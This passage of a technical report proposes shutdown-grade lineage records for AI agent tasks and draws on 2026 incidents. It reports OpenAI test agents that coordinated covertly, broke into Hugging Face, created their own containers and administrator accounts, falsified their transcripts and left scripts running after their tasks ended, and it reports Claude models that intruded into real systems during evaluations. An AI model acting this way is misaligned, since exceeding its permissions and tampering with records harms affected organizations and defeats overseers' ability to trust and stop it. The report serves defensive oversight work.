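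Alibaba's data became much cleaner between 2021 and 2022, so the older error rates probably overstate what a well-run system loses now. But these traces come mostly from services that handle the same kinds of request millions of times a day, so their engineers have far more chances to notice a service that mishandles path numbers than the developers of a new agent tool that runs a few times a week.

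## Evidence from the AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to find out what their own agents had done days or months earlier. Both worked from transcripts, which contain the full text of a single agent run, including the agent's reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. A transcript holds far more than a trace of the same run, and none of the incident reports attributes a gap to sampling or an expired retention window, so the incidents can't show how much sampled tracing would have lost. But even the transcripts had gaps, and the incidents show that investigators may not need a record until months after a run.

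### Two sets of transcripts at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. Between July 11 and July 13, about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

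OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior. Two came from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and began with about 80 transcripts, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI soon added about 200 more, for a total of about 285. It had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain.

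The researchers also received a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Users of a tracing backend normally lack such a second record of the same agents' activity. If a message was on the board but no transcript showed an agent writing it, a transcript had to be missing or incomplete.

They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could trace only three of the 15 to an author among the 285 transcripts, which had been chosen for their connection to the attack. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and traced six. It then drew 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them to the transcripts. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity related to the attack.

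The increase from three authors to six came from a better search of the same data. Reading text to reconstruct lineage can miss relevant records, which is one more reason to doubt an empty result. A lookup by trace identifier doesn't have this problem. The small set also limited what the researchers could conclude. After their second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been, and they did not yet know that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

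On August 3, the researchers asked for a broader collection. OpenAI replied that reconstructing it would take substantial additional time. For the third visit, on August 15, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a plain text search for the board's address in test runs from July 7 to July 13. Together with the original 285, these came to about 1,300 distinct transcripts, so about 180 were in both sets and roughly 100 of the original 285 had not matched the new search.

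The text search worked well because agents had to use the same address to reach the board, but it could not find an agent that communicated only by other means. The same agents had used a different part of the repository as a message board five hours earlier, and some shared files through an outside service. Wijk and colleagues judged that these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

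Outside researchers did not have a nearly complete set of the agents involved until August 15, which was 26 days after OpenAI began to contain the incident. By then, the agents' runs from the week of the attack were long over. OpenAI may have had a fuller list for its own use before that date.

### A hundred messages traced to their authors

Wijk and colleagues repeated their test with the larger set. They drew 100 random messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

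| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but its transcript ends before the message appeared | 3 |
| Found the author, but a container reset had erased that stretch of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found the likely author of a script that sent the message, but not the moment of sending | 1 |
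| Found no author | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the sample had 100 messages. In the text, Wijk and colleagues count 93 messages with a known action, six with only a known author and one with neither.

The researchers found an author for 99 of the 100 messages, so they concluded that agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. They found the action itself for only 93, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded "a bit over 90%" of the activity.

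For a shutdown, the higher figure is more useful to an operator because it concerns whether an agent is on the list at all. But the lower figure matters whenever the missing action started something. In the family of sixteen tasks, suppose C's transcript survives but lacks the ten minutes in which C started C4. The operator then knows about C but has no reason to look for C4.

Container resets caused part of the loss. A container is the closed environment in which an agent runs its commands. When one was reset, the most recent part of the transcript disappeared and the agent's memory went back to an earlier state, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. Resets affected two messages in the sample, both from one agent, which later found them and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Using a separate method, Wijk and colleagues estimated that resets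 erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents reached the board.

Other transcripts stop too early. The three messages in the second row of the table appeared 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the last entry in the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The last of the three came from a background process that the agent had started much earlier. Wijk and colleagues think the agent was probably still running and the end of its transcript is missing, but they can't rule out that the agent had finished and its container had kept going. Either way, the process was active hours after the agent's record ended. Some agents deliberately set up scripts to send information to the board after they had submitted their tasks and stopped.

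Gaps in the records also make it hard to interpret the end of a transcript. A large share of the agents stop at about the same time, early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. That question can stay open after an incident is over, but during one an operator would need to know whether hundreds of agents had stopped or only their records had.

### What a sample of 100 can establish

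Let p be the share of messages whose authors are missing from the set of transcripts. The chance that a random sample of n messages contains none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The researchers found an author for 99 of the 100 sampled messages, so the best single estimate is that 99% of messages came from agents in the set, which is the basis for "well over" 95%. At the usual 95% confidence, up to about 4.7% of messages could have come from agents outside the set, so the sample supports "over 95%". Even if the researchers had found an author for all 100, the limit would have been about 3%, because setting (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3%. Seven of the 100 messages had no recorded action, so by the same reasoning as many as 13% of all messages could lack one.

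If 3% of about 1,200 agents were missing, that would be 36 agents. But the test sampled messages, and some agents wrote far more of them than others, which made those agents much more likely to appear in the sample. If each of the 36 missing agents had written a single message, a sample of 100 from the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages would include at least one of their messages only about 6% of the time. The test is strong evidence that the transcripts cover most of what happened on the board, but it could easily miss a few dozen agents that posted rarely.

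A larger sample would help only up to a point. To have a 95% chance of noticing one missing agent among 1,200, an auditor would need an independent list of all 1,200 and would have to check 1,140 of them, so it would be simpler to check them all. Sampling can measure how good a lineage record is in general, but it can't establish that a particular list is complete.

The researchers also relied on AI agents for most of the checking. The agents read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and made mistakes. For one early draft chart, an analysis agent left out a large amount of data, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Even perfect storage would not prevent this kind of gap, because it arises when the records are analyzed.

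### Work passed between unrelated agents

The agents also influenced one another in ways that a conventional lineage record would not contain. OpenAI's test system had launched them separately, so a trace of the launches would show them as siblings or as unrelated tasks. But on the message board, one agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

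None of these assignments traveled in a call that carries a trace header. An operator who told a system to stop the coordinator and all its descendants would have left the nine running, because the coordinator had not started them. An order to stop the whole test would have reached them. So even with a perfect lineage record, an operator needs some knowledge of how the agents worked together to choose where a shutdown should start.

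Runs in separate tests can also be linked. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents running a different internal model on July 19 found credentials and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier runs had not started these agents, so a search for the earlier runs' descendants would not have found them.

Ordinary spans would have served the researchers better than these transcripts in one respect, because spans record exact times. The transcripts gave only approximate times for the whole run, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the time of each action within the limits it had. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within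 five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. If a trace had been kept, anyone trying to establish which agent acted first could have read the times directly from it.

Agents had also altered some of the records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, some recorded commands differed from the ones that ran, or the recorded output was false. The cases that Wijk and colleagues noticed were all small, easily spotted tests, but they could not exclude subtler ones. Some agents tried to delete messages from the board. The researchers saw no attempt succeed and considered it unlikely that agents had materially changed OpenAI's copy of the board. They could not rule it out, because OpenAI made the copy on July 20, a day after agents gained control of the systems that held the board.

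### The checkpoint that OpenAI found late

From July 20, OpenAI also had to stop agents that were still running, which is a separate job from finding out afterwards who took part in an attack.

OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings before. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test, which were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after a second alert, OpenAI took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed its cyber tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within the week. In these cases OpenAI had a usable record of the activity, and the delay came from how people judged it.

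A third alert came on July 19, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI stopped the active tests and blocked the test suite from running. Responders also shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created for themselves and removed 22 administrator accounts. A list of the runs OpenAI had launched would not have included these containers or accounts, which OpenAI found by investigating the affected systems. They are the closest match in the incident to the descendants this report covers.

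By July 23, OpenAI writes, all workloads involving the family of internal research models "were reported shut down", and it had locked the models' weights, the files that hold what a model has learned. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family, which was still in use and had little traffic. This was six days after the family was reported shut down and nine days after OpenAI began containment.

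OpenAI does not say how it found the checkpoint or why the earlier list left it out, and it does not report that the checkpoint did any harm in the meantime. This case concerns the relationship between versions of a model rather than between tasks, so a trace of requests would not have been the natural place to look it up. Still, OpenAI's list of what could run omitted a checkpoint with no sign that anything was missing, and a list of tasks can fail in the same way.

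The low traffic may be relevant, because little-used services are the easiest to miss in sampled data. Suppose a checkpoint received 20 requests a day and the company looked for active models in traces sampled at 1%. The chance of finding at least one request would be about 18% for a single day and about 76% over a week, so roughly one such checkpoint in four would still not appear after a week. OpenAI has not published the checkpoint's traffic, and nothing in its account suggests that it relied on sampled traces. A company that did rely on them would have an even harder time finding such a checkpoint than OpenAI had.

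### Anthropic's searches

Two days after OpenAI made its incident public on July 21, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. In each, Anthropic and an outside partner had set up the environment incorrectly and left internet access open, and a model had broken into a real organization's systems while working on an exercise.

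Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time. Anthropic told the affected organizations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not detected them. Without the transcripts, Anthropic might never have learned of the incidents.

The 141,006 runs were those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. To select them quickly, Anthropic relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it, and the run ended only when the model had used up its computing budget.

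The transcripts of the January incident were already in storage, but the review missed the incident because they were not on the list to be searched. The three incidents were correctly reported in July, but a reader could easily have taken three as the total. An operator who queries a tracing backend only for services known to run agents faces the same risk.

Anthropic says it then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including subagent logs, training runs and many tests unrelated to security. An initial pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

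Finding all four incidents again is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A scan that missed half of all such incidents at random would still find all four about 6% of the time. These four may also have been easier to detect than others, since an earlier search had already caught three of them. A better reason to trust the result is that the scan was broad and no longer depended on guessing in advance which tests had internet access.

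The incidents provide little evidence about task lineage itself because each run involved a single instance of Claude working alone, with no related agents to list. They do test whether an organization can still find a record months later and whether it knows where to look.

Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Two later METR publications on Anthropic do not check the scan of 481 million transcripts. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on that internal report. The other, a study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research, was published on November 5 and is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its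 own development?*

### How long the records had to last

The delay between an incident and its discovery is how long a record had to last to be useful. The exact dates of Anthropic's earlier incidents are not public, so the table gives the shortest and longest possible delays.

| Incident | Discovery | Delay | Retention windows that would have been too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 11–13 | July 20 | 7–9 days | 8 days, for the start of the attack |
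| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April | July 24 | 85–114 days | 30 days, and 90 days if it happened before April 25 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | August | 182–242 days | 180 days, and exactly six months |

Most tracing services with the default windows described earlier would still have had their data on the Hugging Face attack when OpenAI made the connection. For the April incident, every 30-day window would have closed long before then. Records of the January incident would have expired by the end of July even under LangSmith's maximum retention of 180 days, or if a company had kept its logs for exactly the six months that the EU AI Act will require. A 12-month rule, such as the one for US federal agencies, would have been long enough.

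Records also need to last through the investigation that follows discovery, and that investigation may reach back well before the first alert. OpenAI's account of how its agents learned to leave one another messages goes back to May 8, more than ten weeks before the alert that set off its investigation. METR's researchers needed the July transcripts in mid-August. The record of the January incident would have to last into November for an eight-week investigation agreed in September.

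Sampling would have made discovery unlikely even with unlimited retention. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, because one incident comprised four runs against the same target. If Anthropic had kept a random 1% of its runs, it would have had a 1% chance of holding the January run and a 6.8% chance of holding at least one of the seven. A tail-based sampler with a latency policy would probably have kept some data from these runs, but each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so its trace might have been split into pieces like that of the six-hour task.

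## Rules for a shutdown-grade lineage record

Tracing tools collect a lot of data about some tasks, mostly after they end, and delete it on a fixed schedule. A shutdown needs a little data about every task, available earlier and kept longer. The natural unit is the lineage event, a small entry recording that one task started another, without prompts, outputs or other content. Six rules would make a store of these events shutdown-grade. They assume that agents can't write to the store and that a launcher starts the tasks. A launcher is a component with permission to create processes, containers and scheduled jobs.

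### Write the event before the child starts

In the half-finished family of sixteen, the backend had no span for any of the nine running tasks. To avoid this, the launcher should write the lineage event and wait for the store to confirm it before starting the child.

Writing the record before starting the child is safer if the launcher crashes between the two steps. The record then lists a task that never ran, and an operator sends one unnecessary stop order. If the launcher starts the child first, the crash leaves a running task that the record doesn't list. Databases also write the record first, a practice called write-ahead logging.

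*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents that works this way. An L3M agent is a name in a ledger that lists every agent and its parent. The runtime stores its decisions before it starts any model call or tool that they authorize, so it can resume from what it stored after a crash. However, running an action and recording its result are separate operations, and a crash between them can leave a call whose outcome somebody has to check. Likewise, a launcher may not know after a crash whether C4 started. The event should therefore contain a label for the child, and the launcher should attach that label to the container or job, so that anyone with the event can search for the task.

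The launcher has to write a scheduled job's event when an agent schedules the job. If it waits until the first run, a monthly job can go unrecorded for 31 days.

### Never sample lineage events

Sampling can leave a whole family of tasks without a record, so every lineage event must be recorded regardless of the sampled flag, and no rate limit or tail-based sampling policy may discard it.

The simplest way to ensure this is to send the events through a separate pipeline. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record for every transfer of an agent's state, such as reading a web page, writing to memory or delegating work to a subagent, and suggests that these records could be sent as spans through existing tracing infrastructure. That avoids building a second pipeline, but the records would then pass through the same samplers, export queues and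 retention filters as any other span unless the operator exempted them at every stage.

The launcher also shouldn't rely on the trace header to identify the parent, because a tool that drops the header would make the child look like the root of a new family. If every task receives its own credential when it starts, the launcher can use that credential to identify which task requests a child.

### Refuse the task if the store can't record it

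Tracing libraries drop data when a queue fills up so that monitoring doesn't hold up the application. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for agent runs with the same priority. If the recorder's own code fails, it logs the error and lets the agent continue. It also notes dropped events in a file in the run's record, so a later reader can tell that something is missing. This discloses more than an ordinary trace does, but it doesn't identify a missing child. NovaFabric's optional strict mode doesn't change this, since it only refuses overlapping captures.

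Recording a child task should take priority over starting it. If the lineage store is full or down, the launcher refuses to start the child. The parent can repeat the request with the same label. If the first write succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the label keeps the store from creating a second entry.

This rule reduces availability. A store that is down 0.1% of the time blocks new tasks for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, although running tasks continue. Many operators would accept that for AI agents but not for a payment service, so they might apply the rule only to tasks that can start others autonomously.

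The rule also lets a runaway agent block everyone else by starting enough trivial tasks to fill the store. Shah and Kathrotia list flooding of the recorder as an unsolved problem. A quota for each family would confine the refusals to the family that caused them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues on AI safety research and agent risk management, notes that Anthropic's Managed Agents framework already limits how deeply agents can delegate and how many can run at once in a session.

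### Keep each link until the whole family has ended

A fixed retention window is too short for any task that outlives it. The deletion date should depend on the tasks:

deletion date = last confirmed end in the family + investigation period

A task's end is confirmed when the machine or scheduler shows that nothing with the task's label is running or waiting. A job waiting in a scheduler therefore has no confirmed end, so the record of a monthly job lasts as long as the job exists. A lack of new events isn't enough to confirm an end. In the Hugging Face incident, a background process posted a message hours after its agent's transcript stopped. The store should delete a family's events together, since deleting some early would leave gaps that look like lost events.

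The investigation period has to be long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic's January incident would have required keeping records for about ten months. A year is therefore a reasonable choice, and some security rules already require other logs to be kept that long.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers retain certain information and give it to investigators on request. It lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about an agent's tools as useful for finding causes. This material is bulkier and more sensitive than lineage events, so an operator could delete it sooner and still keep the lineage links.

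When text from a session ends up in an agent's long-term memory, Shah and Kathrotia would keep that part of the session's history for as long as the memory exists. L3M never deletes entries from its ledger.

### Number each parent's children

A store can lose an event after confirming it, for instance through a disk fault or a mistaken deletion. The store should number each parent's children in order so that such a loss is visible even for a task without children.

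As with Alibaba's path numbers, consecutive numbers alone don't reveal the loss of the last child. The store should therefore keep, in the parent's entry, the last number issued and update it in the same transaction that saves the child's event. If C has four jobs, its entry shows 4, and an operator who finds only three events knows one is missing.

Shah and Kathrotia use a hash chain, in which each record contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. Altering or removing a record in the middle breaks the chain. Removing the newest records leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, unless the latest fingerprint is stored elsewhere. A record that nobody wrote also leaves the chain intact, so an operator still needs the numbers to find omissions.

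NovaFabric has code that compares the number of child records with the expected number set for the parent. If some are missing, it marks the parent as partially complete by default. If no expected number was set, it marks the parent as complete as soon as one child's record arrives. Agents often decide how many jobs to start as they go, so there may be no expected number, and C could count as complete with only one of its four jobs on record. Seyedkazemi Ardebili writes that no running part of the software uses this code yet.

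### Compare the record with an independent source

Child numbers can reveal only the loss of events that the store had numbered. A task that bypassed the launcher never had a number, so the operator needs a second list from software that doesn't depend on the launcher. This could be the scheduler's list of jobs or the container platform's list of running containers. Billing data usually arrives later and may not identify individual tasks, but it can reveal a rented machine missing from both lists.

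The comparison between running jobs and lineage events has to go both ways. A running job without a lineage event is an unrecorded task. An event without a running job may belong to a task that ended without confirmation or is about to start.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) applies this idea to what agents report about themselves. Each agent writes a structured record of its steps, while three separate programs log its tool calls, shell commands and file changes. After the session, a script compares the agent's record with the logs to find actions the agent didn't report and actions it may have invented. The script also compares details, so it can catch an agent that reports searching in Montreal when its tool call named Ashburn.

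The comparison gives each session a score between 0 and 1, but a shutdown requires the unmatched entries themselves while the tasks are still running. An operator could run such a comparison every five minutes, though it may miss a task that starts and ends between two runs.

### Starting and stopping a task

Under these rules, a task starts as follows:

1. The parent asks the launcher for a child and presents its credential.
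2. In one transaction, the store checks that neither the parent nor any of its ancestors is closed, raises the parent's child counter by one and saves the lineage event. The event holds the parent's label, the child's label and number, where the child will run, and a launch deadline, for example 60 seconds ahead.
3. If the store doesn't confirm the write, the launcher refuses the request.
4. The launcher starts the child with its label and its own credential. The machine or scheduler rejects launches that arrive after the deadline.
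5. When the machine or scheduler confirms that nothing with that label is running or waiting, the launcher records the end.

Labels can include the line of descent, so that C's fourth job is root/C/4. L3M names its agents this way, so a search for names that begin with an agent's name finds its descendants.

An operator who wants to stop the family does the following:

1. Mark the root as closed, so that the store rejects any new event below it.
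2. List every task without a confirmed end, and check the events under each parent against its counter.
3. Send each listed task a stop order, and remove waiting jobs from queues and schedulers.
4. Search by label for any missing number. If the search fails, cut off the machines and credentials that the missing task could be using.
5. Once the last launch deadline has passed, repeat the listing and the stop orders.
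6. Compare the record with the independent lists, and treat any unmatched task that might belong to the family as a member until someone shows otherwise.
7. Report the family as stopped only if every number has a confirmed end and the comparison leaves no unexplained tasks. Otherwise, report what is missing.

The root has to be closed before the operator lists the jobs, because otherwise C could start a fifth job just after the list is made. For the same reason, the store has to check for closure and save the event in one transaction. The repeat after the deadline catches any child whose event the store accepted just before the closure but that started after the first round of stop orders.

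When L3M retires an agent, it stops the agent's whole subtree, deepest descendants first. The order matters less once the root is closed, because a parent that detects a dead child can't replace it. To stop only C and its jobs, the operator closes C instead of the root.

### The sixteen tasks with one event missing

Suppose the operator stops the family at the same halfway point as before, with nine tasks still running. A disk fault has destroyed the event for C4, so the store holds 15 entries, including one for the root. After closing the root, the operator finds:

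| Parent | Last number issued | Events found | Children without a confirmed end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | B, C |
| A | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| B | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | B3, B4 |
| C | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | C1, C2, C3 |

The operator can stop eight tasks directly, namely the root and the seven in the last column. C's counter shows that a ninth may be running. The operator doesn't know which machine it is on, because that information was in the lost event, but its label must be root/C/4. A search of the scheduler and the machines for that label finds C4.

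C4 might have started tasks too, and its counter disappeared with its entry, so the operator also searches for labels that begin with root/C/4. If neither search finds anything, the operator reports that eight tasks have stopped and one is unaccounted for.

How the event went missing determines which check can reveal it.

| What went wrong | C's counter | What reveals C4 |
|---|---|---|
| The store saved the event and later lost it | 4 | The gap in C's numbers |
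| The store was down and the launcher started C4 anyway | 3 | Comparison with an independent list |
| Someone restored a backup from before C4 started | 3 | Comparison with an independent list |
| A script started C4 without using the launcher | 3 | Comparison, if the list covers that machine |

In the restored-backup case, the operator followed every rule when C4 started, but the store would hold a consistent record of an earlier moment. Anyone who restores a backup should compare it with the independent lists before relying on it.

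### What current proposals adopt

| Proposal | Closest match to the rules | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenach and colleagues | Records before actions; permanent, unsampled ledger of agents | Proofs about permissions; success rates on 37 programming tasks |
| Shah and Kathrotia | Records before each transfer of state, including delegation | Fault detection in 240 test runs |
| Vispute and Kadam | Comparison with independent logs | Early use on one diagnostic agent; wider validation is ongoing |
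| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Count of expected children, not yet in use | Software tests; no new experiments |
| Bengio and colleagues | Secure, tamper-evident logs of agents' actions | Review of practice |
| Ezell and colleagues | Retention of information for investigators | Conceptual framework |

Shah and Kathrotia's experiment comes closest to testing a record of delegation. They ran 120 normal sequences of agent steps and 120 with a deliberate fault, such as a subagent exceeding its permissions. Their full records revealed 98.3% of the faults, while spans in OpenTelemetry's format for generative AI revealed 23.3% and raised false alarms in 35% of the normal runs. The faults involved the content and permissions passed between steps, so the result shows that the records are useful for diagnosis, but not how often a delegation goes unrecorded.

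Bengio and colleagues describe auditability as keeping agents' activity "reconstructible and verifiable". The practices they list under it include logs for operators, ledgers for users and protection against tampering, but not a check that no task is missing.

No paper in this group reports a test of whether an operator can list every running descendant of an agent. Such a test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could start a known number of tasks, crash the launcher and the store at random moments, delete some events, and count the running tasks that the stop procedure neither found nor flagged as missing.

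### Whether unsampled traces are enough

An operator could skip most of these rules and record every agent trace, as MLflow advises. The tools already exist, each span records its parent, and few agent systems produce enough traces to overload these tools. This approach is sufficient if every task runs for a few seconds and ends when its parent process does, because killing the root process then stops all its descendants, and the traces are needed only to explain what happened.

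Full sampling isn't enough when a task can run for hours on another machine or wait in a scheduler, because it doesn't close the gaps left by running tasks, full queues and retention windows. An operator can close them by exporting a record at the start of every task, blocking the task until the record is safe, extending retention and storing child counts. With these changes, tracing software is a reasonable way to build a lineage record.

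### Permissions that expire

A stronger objection is that operators don't need a complete list at all. Each task could receive a permission, often called a lease, that lasts for a few minutes unless a central service renews it. To stop a family, the operator tells the service to stop renewing its leases. An unrecorded task then loses its permission along with the others. If T is the length of a lease, every task stops within:

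T + clock error + time the machine needs to kill a task

With ten-minute leases, the whole family would stop in a little over ten minutes. The method also works on dormant jobs, because a monthly job that wakes up after the shutdown has to request a new lease, and the service denies it.

If a parent could give its child a fresh ten-minute lease without the central service's approval, a chain of successors could keep the family running, just as such a chain can outlast a retention window. A child's lease must therefore end no later than its parent's, and only the central service may renew it. The lease must also carry the family's label, or the service can't identify which renewals to refuse.

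The renewal service also needs to keep a record of closed families that survives restarts. Without it, the service would start renewing their leases again after a restart. Shah and Kathrotia describe research on a similar problem, in which a single user approval could take effect several times because agents received new single-use tokens when they retried, delegated or recovered from a crash. The remedy was for the issuer to keep a permanent count.

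L3M has a related limit based on quantity. Each agent has an allowance of model calls and can lend part of it to its children. For one round of lending:

sum of the children's allowances + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's original allowance

If the root has 1,000 calls and lends 300 to each of its three subagents, the family can't make more than 1,000 calls in total, however many jobs the subagents start. The limit doesn't restrict how long the family runs, since a subagent that wakes once a month and makes ten calls could last 30 months on its 300. Eisenach and colleagues have proved the limit only for a single round of lending, so later loans and returns would need a further proof.

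An outage of the lineage store only makes the launcher refuse new tasks, but if the lease renewal service is down for longer than a lease lasts, every task in the system stops, including the legitimate ones. Leases also stop only what depends on them, so a task that loses a lease controlling access to a company's database can still compute and use the open internet. Leases are much more effective when the machine itself kills any container whose lease has expired.

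Enforced leases are better than a lineage record for stopping unrecorded tasks, because a task that nobody knows about stops by default. But leases don't show which tasks existed, or whether one of them had already placed a job with an outside service that doesn't check leases. The lineage record can supply the names and locations needed to search for those tasks and jobs. In the example, leases would stop C4 within minutes even if the operator never found it, and investigators would know from the gap in C's numbers that it had existed.

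### Tasks started outside the recorded path

The rules guarantee that any task the launcher started either appears on the operator's list or leaves a gap, unless the store loses both the event and the evidence that it existed. The guarantee does not cover tasks started any other way.

An agent with shell access can leave a program running in the background or schedule a job on the machine. An agent with stolen credentials can create containers and accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It could also rent a machine from another company, which would not appear in the launcher or the operator's scheduler. Shah and Kathrotia list such unlogged side channels as an open problem in their design.

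Operators can close some of these routes by confining agents, but this can make the agents less capable. L3M starts processes only from a fixed list of programs, and commands in its sandboxed shell have no network access and end at a time limit. When Eisenach and colleagues removed the shell, leaving only tools whose effects the runtime could reverse or had limited in advance, the success rate on their programming tasks fell from 41.7% to 27.0%. Their argument for confinement doesn't cover the unsandboxed shell that an administrator can grant an agent. Their proofs cover individual checks, and they argue, but haven't proved, that the checks work together.

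Independent lists narrow the gap only for the systems they cover. A machine's process list can reveal a background program on that machine but not a job in another company's data center. If agents can start programs without the launcher or the scheduler, both lists can miss the same programs and still agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that the record is complete.

A shutdown report should name the launchers, machines and accounts it covers and the time of the last comparison. If the family had internet access or credentials for outside services, the operator also has to check network logs and account activity on those services, and revoke the credentials, before claiming that nothing is still running elsewhere.

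## What complete recording would cost

Storing every lineage event costs very little, even for an operator with a million agent runs a day. Costs rise sharply if the operator also keeps prompts, outputs and screenshots, or pays for AI models to read them. The rules for a shutdown-grade record add other costs because they require the store to stay available, resist intruders and confirm each event before a task can start.

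### The size and price of an event

The recorder described in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) writes a structured entry for each agent action, such as a tool call or a delegation, and links the entries in a hash chain. In tests with synthetic actions, an entry took 512 bytes on average, compared with 272 for a plain log entry. Most of the difference comes from extra fields, such as who approved the action. The protection against tampering adds only 36 bytes.

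Shah and Kathrotia use the 512-byte figure for an illustration. A run with 1,000 events produces about half a megabyte, and a million such runs a day produce about half a terabyte. Their own recorder gave similar sizes, with an average of 524 bytes per entry and 530 for a delegation. Over a year, the illustration comes to:

1,000,000 runs × 1,000 events × 512 bytes × 365 days ≈ 187 TB

AWS's object storage price list, *Amazon S3*, lists table storage at $0.0265 per gigabyte per month for the first 50 TB in the Oregon region. If that rate applied to all 187 TB, storage would cost about $4,950 a month, or $59,400 a year. The first year would cost about half that because the data would still be accumulating. Storing six million events for a year costs about one dollar.

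A shutdown needs even less data than this, because the illustration has an event for every action, while a lineage record has one only when a task starts or ends. The family of sixteen tasks needs 32 entries, or about 16 KB. A million such families a day would produce 6 TB a year, which costs about $160 a month to store.

How the operator writes events can affect the cost more than their size does. AWS charges $0.005 per 1,000 writes, so writing each of the illustration's billion daily events separately would cost $5,000 a day, about 30 times as much as the storage. If the store instead collected events for 50 milliseconds and saved them together, each write would hold about 580 events, and the writes would cost about $9 a day. A small system has fewer events to combine, but it also pays for fewer writes. With a thousand families of sixteen tasks a day, writing every event separately would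 cost 16 cents a day.

AWS's cheaper storage classes can be expensive for small records. Several of them bill any object below 128 KB as if it were 128 KB, so an event stored on its own would be billed as if it were 256 events. Two of the archive classes also add 40 KB of metadata per object, which is 80 times the size of an event. Operators who use these classes should first combine many events into one file.

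Plain object storage also can't perform the transaction that each task start requires. A practical design would keep unfinished families in a database and move finished ones to object storage in bulk. A database costs more per gigabyte, but it would hold only a small part of the data.

### Full traces, prompts and screenshots

Ordinary spans are several times larger than lineage events. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a two-service application handled 70,400 requests per second and generated 330 MB of trace data per second. That is about 4.7 KB per request, or 2.3 KB for each service, and the data included no prompts or model outputs.

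The text of an agent run is much larger still. At about four bytes per token, a transcript of five million tokens takes up 20 MB, and that is a plausible length for the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read. Screenshots add the most. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that archiving them for a thousand steps takes hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

The table gives monthly storage costs at AWS's $0.0265 rate, assuming that each run has sixteen tasks, 1,000 actions and 500 MB of screenshots.

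| What the operator keeps | Size per run | 10,000 runs a day, kept for a year | 1 million runs a day, kept for 30 days | 1 million runs a day, kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts and ends of tasks | 16 KB | $1.60 | $13 | $160 |
| One 512-byte event per action | 512 KB | $50 | $410 | $4,950 |
| One span per action, without text | 2.3 MB | $220 | $1,800 | $22,000 |
| Full text of the run | 20 MB | $1,900 | $16,000 | $190,000 |
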